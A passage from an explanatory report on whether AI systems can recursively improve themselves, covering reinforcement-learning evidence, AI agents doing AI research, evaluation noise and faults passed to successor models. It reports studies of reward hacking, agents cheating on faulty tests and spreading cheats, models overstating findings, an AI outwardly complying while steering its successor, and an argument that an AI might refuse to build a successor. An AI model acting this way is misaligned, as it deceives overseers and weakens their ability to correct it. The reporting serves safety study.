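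**If capacity is insufficient**, improvement may be possible but too slow or expensive in practice. Song and colleagues' smallest models could answer some mathematics problems but could not check their answers well enough to improve. Schaul says this limit may be temporary because computing power keeps growing. A software intelligence explosion could not rely on that growth, because by definition it has to work with a fixed stock of chips.

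Training can go wrong even when the check on the model's output is reliable. The survey describes runs on programming tasks in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the tests were genuine.

### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or only "sharpens" it, making solutions it could already find more likely. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem with success rate p,

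pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 1 per cent chance of solving it in one attempt (pass@1) and a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises only pass@1, it has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but if pass@256 also rises, the model may have become able to solve new ones.

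Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the main case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts at a problem. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

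More recent studies have found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model answered correctly only after training, but the base model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. The team therefore cancelled a planned longer run.

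Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also argue for sharpening, but their evidence is more ambiguous. Training raised their model's pass@1 from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and its pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They point out that the base model could already solve nearly everything, but sharpening alone would not predict the rise in pass@256.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues, who found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved, which hid the gain in the average. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the trained model lost 6.3 per cent of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4 per cent. Some of this turnover is probably chance, since a problem the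 model solves 0.3 per cent of the time has a 46 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues therefore also changed the training to concentrate on problems the model failed in all eight attempts. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost 100 per cent, so more practice on that problem can hardly raise it. They penalised the wrong answers on the unsolved problems, which shifts probability towards approaches the model has not yet tried. GRPO can't learn from these problems, because its advantages are all zero when every attempt fails.

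| Test | Measure | Base model | Standard training (GRPO) | Training focused on unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | pass@1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500 | pass@256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain over the base model amounts to three problems. On two other benchmarks, the new method matched or barely exceeded the base model at 256 attempts. The results show that the narrowing can be avoided, but they are weaker evidence that this kind of training greatly expands what a model can do.

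Cai and colleagues obtained a larger expansion by finding problems at the limit of a model's ability, adding a few worked solutions from a teacher and then applying reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while standard training lowered it by 0.5. A frontier model improving itself would have no stronger teacher, although it could get new information from experiments.

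Both sides may be partly right. When Tang and colleagues trained their trillion-weight model, they saw an early "discovery" phase, which expanded the range of problems the model could solve, and then a long phase of sharpening. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), sampling the base model in a way that favours its most likely answers did not consistently reproduce the gains from training, so simple sharpening doesn't seem to explain all of them.

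Sharpening small skills can create large ones, so the distinction matters less for recursive improvement than it may seem. Suppose a task has 30 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a billion attempts, so no realistic amount of sampling would find a solution. If training makes each step 95 per cent reliable, the model will complete the task 21 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but the whole task would count as a new ability under the pass@256 test. The model can then train on its successes and attempt longer tasks.

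This only works if the model can already produce the useful steps and if sharpening doesn't remove others that later tasks will need. Most of the experiments that found sharpening also used small models and a fixed set of problems. They are better evidence of the limits of one standard training method than of what a frontier company could achieve with new tasks and far more training.

### Where checks are cheap

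In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank checks by reliability and find that self-improvement generally works better with more reliable checks. Proof checkers rank highest because they accept only valid proofs. A model can therefore learn from a mathematical statement written in a formal language, however difficult, as long as it sometimes proves the statement or can break it into easier parts.

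Programming comes next. Running code and its tests takes little compute, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Below that are tasks such as writing essays, holding conversations and judging research ideas, where another model has to evaluate the output. Davidson and colleagues note that models sometimes prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. That preference could guide training, but there is no objective measure of good prose to check the judge against. A model's confidence in its own answer takes the least compute to obtain, but it is the least reliable signal.

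In other fields, good checks can be slow and expensive. A laboratory experiment can show whether a molecule binds to a protein, for example, but the result may be noisy. Chan and colleagues expect that biology may have to rely more on such feedback, so success in mathematics and programming doesn't guarantee similar gains in biology.

In AI research, it is easy to check whether training code runs and whether a change improves a small model's score. Checking whether the same change helps a frontier model may take a training run of several months. Researchers have no automatic way to check whether a question was worth asking.

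## How well AI carries out AI research

Language models are far better at some kinds of AI research work than at others. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, sorts the work of a frontier company into six categories: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. It splits these into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement).

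OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of its researchers' coding agents into the same six categories. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code was already the largest category in January, while technical help and monitoring training runs grew notably over the period. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

That small share doesn't prove that agents plan badly, because a decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The UK's AI Security Institute describes the same division of labour across AI companies in its *Technical primer* of November 2026.

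### Writing code, running experiments and debugging

Models are strongest at writing code. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench, which tests how well models fix problems in real software. That is probably close to the highest possible score, since such tests contain some faulty questions.

A change that passes the tests may still be poor code. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported in a March 2026 entry in its *Notes* that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the test-passing changes written by recent agents.

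Agents have also become good at running other people's experiments. CORE-Bench tests whether they can reproduce the results of published papers by installing the software, running it and reading off the findings. The best score rose from 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025, according to *AI R&D Automation*, a summary of the Import AI article.

The evidence on debugging is mixed. OpenAI's researchers report that agents excel at fixing faults in research infrastructure. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had failed, but attendance has dropped, and one team has stopped holding them. However, Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own research-debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. A plausible reason for the difference is that a broken server produces an error message, while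 a mistake in a training method may only make a score slightly worse than expected.

Many of the successes also depend on supervision. Over six months, OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

### Research with a fixed score

If people supply the question and an automatic way to score results, agents can do nearly everything else. They propose a change, write the code, run the experiment, check the score and try again.

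The most striking result comes from the *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). The agents worked on a problem from AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The usual score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers,

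PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where "student" is the accuracy of the strong model after learning from the weak one, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after learning from correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

The summary *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research* reports that AI agents scored 0.97, while the best method that people had tuned scored 0.23. Running an agent cost $22 an hour. The experiments used two small models, with half a billion and four billion weights. The human score came from tuning existing methods, so it may not be the best that people could do with the same effort. People also helped the agents explore by giving each of nine agents a different vague direction. Those agents tried 11 families of methods, whereas agents without directions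 converged on a few ideas. Some of the agents' submissions exploited the scoring instead of solving the problem.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents a task in August 2026 that is closer to everyday AI development. They had to improve the optimiser of a small language model, which is the algorithm that adjusts the weights, so that training reached a given level of accuracy in fewer steps. The starting version needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, as Build Fast with AI's *AI news today August 24 2026* (2026) reports, and therefore closed

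(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82%

of the gap, in a run of at most eight days and without internet access. Dozens of people had taken months to set the record.

None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients of the winning runs all resembled published ones. The models also differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. This suggests that research judgement is improving along with the models, even on a task where much of the work can be judged by its score.

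*An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. Muon, an optimiser developed through original human research in 2024, is a deep improvement that cut the training time of a similar small model by 21 per cent. An AI system, by contrast, made a piece of chip-level code more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version, and the experts who set the task described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Improvements in execution are still valuable, but fewer of them may remain to be found.

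Agents remain further behind people at post-training. In PostTrainBench, an agent receives a small pretrained model and must train it to do well on tests of mathematics, conversation and other skills. Import AI's *LLMs training other LLMs; 72B distributed training run* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 per cent and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 per cent roughly six months later. *AI R&D Automation* gives slightly later scores of 25 to 28 per cent for the best agents, compared with 51 per cent for versions of the same small models that human teams had trained.

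### Proposing ideas

Language models produce research ideas easily, but it is hard to tell which ones are good. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which experts reviewed ideas written by language models, and human researchers then implemented them. The ideas often looked convincing but turned out not to work. To address this, the paper presents a system that implements hundreds of ideas in parallel and returns the results to the model.

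Predicting which ideas will work would reduce the number of experiments a team has to run. If one idea in ten works, a team needs ten experiments on average for each success. If it can discard enough bad ideas in advance that one in five of the remaining ideas works, it needs only five. Wen and colleagues studied such predictions in *Predicting empirical AI research outcomes with language models* (2025). Chan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI systems can, in some situations, predict more accurately than human experts which ideas will succeed. They add that AI systems are sometimes also better than human experts at choosing the next step in a project.

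*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test of whether models can come up with an important idea themselves. For the idea, Owen and Bye chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had finished training before SDPO was published, and neither had internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and was asked to invent a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

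Epoch AI estimated that Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, after correcting for the fact that Sol's method slowed training and that part of the improvement came from steps the task's rules did not allow. Without these corrections, the figure was 35 per cent. Even the smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups.

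Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and so did not have to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. The models had trouble making the method work even when they had the right idea.

Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had succeeded, and most human projects of this size probably don't produce anything as good, so the 15 per cent figure does not mean that an AI researcher is worth 15 per cent of a human one. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same task, the same computing time and no knowledge of the answer. The test does show that these models could not reliably produce a good new method on request, but it covers only one method.

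### Interpreting results and deciding what to do next

Some of the best evidence on research judgement comes from agents that had to carry out a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) obtained the research questions of two unpublished papers from their writers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The answers were not on the internet or in any training data.

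An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The original researchers then graded its two papers on a conference scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The paper on personas received a 2 and the other a 1. Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance of at least a weak accept, with a median of 30 per cent.

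The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. People intervened only to repair a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The original researchers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

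The agents began making mistakes once results came in. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it settled on one after five hours because an early test looked promising. The other agent dropped its hypotheses one by one after small, weak experiments and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original project, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Each agent started with its most ambitious idea and rejected ideas too quickly, so it ended up with its weakest one.

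Both agents could also ask a separate copy of the model to review their drafts. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. Both used less than half of their budget for model use.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at recognising bad research than at doing good research, a gap like the one that lets a model improve by filtering its own answers. If so, training could use a model's judgements of research as a reward. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

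The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to a different approach. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and another scaffold produced similar failures, so the problem was probably not specific to one model. Two members of the team acknowledge in an essay on the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position in the debate over recursive self-improvement and that this could have influenced the work.

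The AI Scientist, an automated system described in *Nature* in March 2026, generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, a far lower bar than the main conference standard that Kirgis and colleagues used. Peer reviewers also judge whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to present, while recursive improvement requires results that someone wants to build on.

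### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to express such abilities as one number. METR estimates how long skilled people take over each of a set of tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It refers to human working time, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

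A 50 per cent chance of success is too low for many purposes. If β is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours succeeds on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks, but it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about five minutes.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR revised its estimate for recent models in early 2026 to a doubling every three and a half months or so, which implies about elevenfold growth a year. *The Model Avalanche* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Extending both trends from that point gives the following dates.

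| Horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | September 2027 | October 2026 |
| One working month (167 hours) | November 2028 | May 2027 |
| Six working months (1,000 hours) | May 2030 | February 2028 |

So far, the faster trend looks more accurate. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while the slower trend would have put the horizon at under two days. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's claim doesn't use METR's measure and its agents work under human direction. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

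The faster trend is uncertain. *METR Time Horizons* itself predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing power and companies could no longer expand it as quickly. Readers of the article pointed out that the 80 per cent horizon seemed to have returned to its earlier, slower growth, and that some METR staff suspected noise in the recent 50 per cent figures.

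The measure also leaves out much of what researchers do, because it covers coding tasks, for which success is fairly easy to define. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues worked coherently for six days, so the length of the project was not their main problem. A long horizon shows that a model can finish a long task someone else has specified, but not that it would choose a task worth doing.

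### What the breakthroughs in mathematics suggest

In autumn 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 other problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

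These results suggest that language models do more than recombine known answers. Long proofs and AI research both require new ideas, a choice of intermediate steps and a willingness to abandon approaches that fail. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that skill in mathematics will carry over to AI research. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because of the pace of progress in mathematics.

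Some of the new results are also close to computing practice. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they credited the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra. One might expect an AI that can invent such an algorithm to invent a better training algorithm too.

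The main reason for doubt is that failed attempts do unusually little harm in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model started from about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on about 9 per cent of them. Where a computer can check the proofs, the failures waste computing power but do no other harm.

If AI agents made 4,000 attempts at AI research with the same success rate, and a judge accepted 90 per cent of the good results and 10 per cent of the bad ones, the judge would accept about 335 good results and 363 bad ones. More than half of the accepted findings would therefore be false. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies this kind of validation as the new bottleneck for AI in science generally.

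Experiments also take more computing time than attempts at a proof. If each of the 4,000 attempts used as much computing time as one model received in Epoch AI's test, they would need 12 million GPU-hours. A company with 100,000 spare chips could do that in five days, so a brute-force search is realistic for small experiments. It would be impossible if each attempt required a full-sized training run. Mathematicians had also already chosen most of the famous problems, whereas in AI research choosing the problem is a large part of the work.

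Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI mostly tested models from before the autumn, so their results may already understate what AI can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which supplied the ideas for the network algorithm. Evidently a model can excel at a precisely stated problem and still be unreliable at ordinary research work.

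The breakthroughs are therefore strong evidence that models can have original ideas, and weaker evidence that they can interpret a noisy experiment or choose a good question. We should expect similar progress first in the parts of AI research that most resemble mathematics, such as making code faster or improving an optimiser against a fixed score. The two essayists from Kirgis's team also expect faster progress there, but doubt that it will lead to broad recursive self-improvement. Whether it does depends on how much of frontier development is open-ended research and how much is steady improvement on well-defined measures. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the proportions. If most of it is steady improvement, weak judgement would limit recursive self-improvement much less than these tests suggest.

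## False gains and faults passed to successors

If AI agents propose thousands of changes to a model, many of the changes will do nothing or make it slightly worse, but some of these will still score well on a test. A company that keeps too many of them will end up with a worse model, even though every change it accepted looked like an improvement.

### How good the test has to be

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Agents propose 100 changes, of which 10 each make the model 1 per cent better and 90 each make it 0.5 per cent worse. A test passes 80 per cent of the good changes and 5 per cent of the bad ones. On average, the developers keep 8 good changes and 4.5 bad ones, for a net gain of about

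8 × 1% − 4.5 × 0.5% = 5.75%.

More than a third of the accepted changes do harm, but the model still improves. Now suppose that only 2 of the 100 changes are good and that the test passes 20 per cent of the bad ones. The developers keep 1.6 good changes and 19.6 bad ones, and the result is a loss:

1.6 × 1% − 19.6 × 0.5% = −8.2%.

Either problem alone is enough to turn the gain into a small loss.

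| | Test passes 5% of bad changes | Test passes 20% of bad changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 good changes in 100 | +5.75% | −1% |
| 2 good changes in 100 | −0.85% | −8.2% |

In general, let q be the share of proposals that are good, g the gain from a good change and h the harm from a bad one. If the test passes a share a of the good changes and b of the bad ones, the model improves only when

a/b > (1 − q)h / (qg).

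The ratio a/b measures how well the test separates good changes from bad. To keep the model from getting worse, the ratio must be above 4.5 in the first example, where it is 16, and above 24.5 in the second, where it is only 4. As the easy improvements run out, q and g fall, so the required ratio rises and the test has to improve.

Small gains are also harder to measure. Suppose a model answers half the questions on a test correctly, a good change adds one percentage point and a bad one takes away half a point. With 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts the difference between two models by about 2.2 points, which is more than either effect. A pass mark low enough to keep 80 per cent of the good changes would let through about 57 per cent of the bad ones. Getting that down to 5 per cent would take roughly 14,000 questions, or 55,000 if the effects were half as large. (Fewer would do if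 the two models tend to get the same questions wrong.)

Picking the best of many attempts makes this worse. If an agent uses the 1,000-question test to evaluate 20 changes that have no real effect, the best one will appear to gain about 3 points on average. The models in Epoch AI's research test similarly repeated a training run until it scored well, then overstated the result.

More questions don't help if the change works only in small models. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at frontier scale, although researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and may learn to do it better. A company can't give each change its own three-month training run, so it has to test many of them together. If the bundle makes the model 8 per cent worse, the developers will probably notice and go back to the old version, losing only that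 round's progress. If the bundle makes the model 5.75 per cent better, they will probably keep all of it, including the harmful changes.

### Models that aim at the score

The bad changes considered so far pass the tests by luck. But a model trained by reinforcement learning has learned to get high scores, and it may find ways to do so without improving anything. This reward hacking raises the false-pass rate b, and adding test questions won't lower it if they all share the same weakness. Liu and colleagues warn that an evaluation that differs from the real objective can misdirect the whole process, with errors building up from round to round. The risk is greatest if the system can also change its own tests. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the work they surveyed avoids this by measuring improvement against a fixed, external standard.

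It is hard to tell whether a model aims to do the task or to get a high score, because both motives usually lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed about their grader, the automatic process that scores their work. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded task completion and company leaders preferred honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

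A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied. The run trained only capabilities, not safety, so these figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

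The effect may also depend on the model. In a course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model, and could not (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't turn every model into a reward-seeker, but nobody yet knows which differences in training explain the two results.

One way to study this is to ask how fast a habit spreads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics. Let π be the share of a model's attempts that show some behaviour, and Ā the average advantage those attempts earn, meaning how far they score above the rest of their group. With κη a constant for the training recipe, each batch of training multiplies π by about

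exp(κηĀ).

If κηĀ is 0.01, a habit that starts in one attempt in 1,000 will reach one in ten after about 460 batches, and a habit that starts in one attempt in a million will take about 1,150. A rarer habit takes longer to spread, but it still spreads if the advantage lasts. By the same equation, developers can suppress a bad habit if their grader reliably detects and penalises it. After fitting the constant on a single run, the Beam team used a version of the equation to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79.

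Variety in training may favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards earns reward on almost every kind of task, while a trick that exploits one kind of task works only on that kind. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. This is a problem for recursive improvement, because a model needs broad experience to keep learning. The evidence is still mostly theoretical. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, which would let researchers test such arguments.

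### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad habits can also spread without changes to the weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade the kind of code that would pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. About a third of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked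 better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

For a research loop, it matters whether a habit of cheating outlasts the task. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39 per cent for fresh agents given only their predecessors' notes, so the notes passed on little of the habit. The habit could last much longer if developers trained a model on the accepted work, since that would put it into the weights.

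Most of the models Vaid tested were open to this influence, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid adds that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid's experiments also used a test that honest code could not pass, which gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat.

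### Traits carried by unrelated data

A model might pass a fault to its successor even after developers remove every visible cheat from the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Numbers from a misaligned teacher also made students misaligned. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

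A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start with the same weights and the teacher's trait comes from a small shift Δ in them. If the student learns to imitate the teacher's output on any input at all, one small training step moves the student's weights by

ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the size of the step and J records how strongly each weight affects the output on that input. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's shift is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. To first order, imitation therefore pulls the student towards the teacher and never away, whatever the data are about. If the two models start from different weights, the same argument doesn't apply.

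Some improvement loops meet this condition. In Tan and colleagues' system, each training run starts from the same original model and uses data written by improved versions of it. An automatic check can remove wrong answers from the data, but it might not remove a trait that correct answers carry. A newly pretrained successor with different starting weights should be less likely to pick up such a trait, although it can still learn faults that are visible in the data.

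### Would an AI build its own replacement?

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a capable AI might refuse to take part in recursive improvement. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because they don't know how to make it share their goals. An AI with its own goals faces the same problem with its successor. If it can't be sure that a more capable successor will share those goals, building one could mean losing whatever it cares about. Good also worried that a machine might decline to design its replacement, but Salib is more specific because he explains why it would.

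An AI has reason to object to a successor only if it cares about the long-term future, and a model can be very good at research without caring about that. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that a "motivation", meaning something that helps predict a model's behaviour, can be as modest as wanting every opening bracket in code to have a closing one. An AI that cares only about its score on the current task will help build a successor if that earns a good score.

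Developers can also train models to work on their successors. Refusing earns no reward, so training should make refusal rarer through the same process that reinforces other habits. Language models already do much of the work on their successors, which suggests that reluctance is not slowing recursive improvement today. But this is weak evidence about how a future AI with lasting goals and a better understanding of its situation would behave. Such an AI might also comply outwardly while using its position to influence the successor.

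An AI may even be able to preserve its own goals in its successors. Changing the scaffold doesn't alter the weights, and a short round of post-training may change the model's goals very little, so an AI could improve itself in small steps and check each version. If subliminal learning transmits goals as well as it transmits a preference for owls, the AI might also be able to pass on its goals through training data. An AI that expected a rival company to build a more capable system anyway would have another reason to go ahead.

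Salib's argument is therefore a reason to think that some AI systems might hesitate, but not a barrier that anyone should count on. The last reply is the least reassuring, because an AI that learns how to preserve its own goals in a successor removes one obstacle to rapid improvement, and people benefit only if they would want the successor to have those goals.

### Faults that slow the loop and faults that don't

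A fault slows the improvement loop if it makes the next round of research worse. False gains from luck or reward hacking do this, and so would a refusal to build a successor.

Forgetting can slow the loop as well, even with a perfect checker. Jiang (2026), in *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?*, studies a mathematical model of a system that sets itself new problems close to ones it can already solve. The system may forget any problem it is no longer training on. In Jiang's example, the possible problems double in number every L steps. If a share ε is lost at each step, what the system can solve keeps growing only when

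2(1 − ε)ᴸ > 1.

For L = 10, the loss has to stay below 6.7 per cent. The system can tolerate losses up to this limit if, for example, it records which problem each new one came from, so that it doesn't go back. A system that moves at random between neighbouring problems can stall when the loss is only about 0.2 per cent. These are worst cases, but they show that excluding wrong answers isn't enough if the system loses old abilities.

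Developers have a strong incentive to fix faults like these, because they eventually lead to disappointing models. That incentive is much weaker when a model is good at research but has the wrong aims, because the model still builds a more capable successor. The loop can then accelerate while passing the fault on. Chan and colleagues warn that, without enough oversight, misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors.

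A reward-seeking AI that works well only where someone can check the results will do poor work on research direction, which slows progress, but it may still be excellent at making training code faster. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research argues that the main near-term danger from such systems is that they may fail to steer AI development safely for this reason. Much safety research is difficult to check, so it could fall behind while capabilities improve quickly. Redwood Research adds that an AI's motives may change during deployment, for instance through context shared between copies, so a test at the start may not reflect the motives of the system that later does the research.

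Finding these faults requires testing a model's behavior as well as its abilities, and having access to the places where it works. In November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

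## How much each round must add to outrun diminishing returns

Even if every change the developers keep is a real gain, the loop may slow down. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. But a better model can also do more work. Progress accelerates only if the amount of work the model can do grows faster than the amount each new improvement requires.

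### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence for the first effect comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). One of their cases is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, according to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the American think tank EIG. Bloom and colleagues found similar results in other industries, including agriculture and drug development.

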